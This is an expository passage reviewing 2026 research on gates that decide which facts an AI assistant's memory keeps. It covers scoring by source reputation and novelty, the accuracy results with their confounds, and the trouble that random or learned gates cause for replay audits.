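Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, test a gate that decides which facts an AI assistant should keep. The gate scores each fact on its source's reputation and reliability, and on how much the fact differs from those already stored. Facts that score above a threshold go into the active store, and the rest go into an archive. The gate isn't model-free, because a learned model measures the difference between facts.

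In the main test, the gate received 10 correct facts and 40 wrong ones, and a language model then answered questions from the store. The model got 13.3% right without the gate and 100% with it. Answers were scored against known facts, so the score doesn't depend on the gate's rule. But the correct facts were all labeled with reputable sources and the wrong ones with poor sources, so the gate could separate them largely by label. When 5% of the reputable sources contained errors, accuracy in a similar test fell from 98% to 78%.

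A model can answer accurately from a store that contains many errors. In a test with facts from Wikipedia, the gate admitted all 73 correct facts and between 29 and 37 of the 292 wrong ones, so roughly 30% of the facts in the store were wrong. The model still answered 98.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 85.2% without the gate. The errors often didn't affect its answers because its training had already covered the countries and companies in question, whereas a program that pays every row in a payments table would also pay the wrong ones.

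Some of these gates also can't pass a replay test. *Learning What to Retain* (2026) stores each record with a probability based on its relevance and novelty, so the same record can be stored on one run and dropped on the next. This randomness helps the system learn, but an auditor would need the random draw as well as the record. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* raises a different problem because it learns the weights in its score. A team using such a gate would have to save the weights as part of the rule version and repeat its tests each time it trained new ones.
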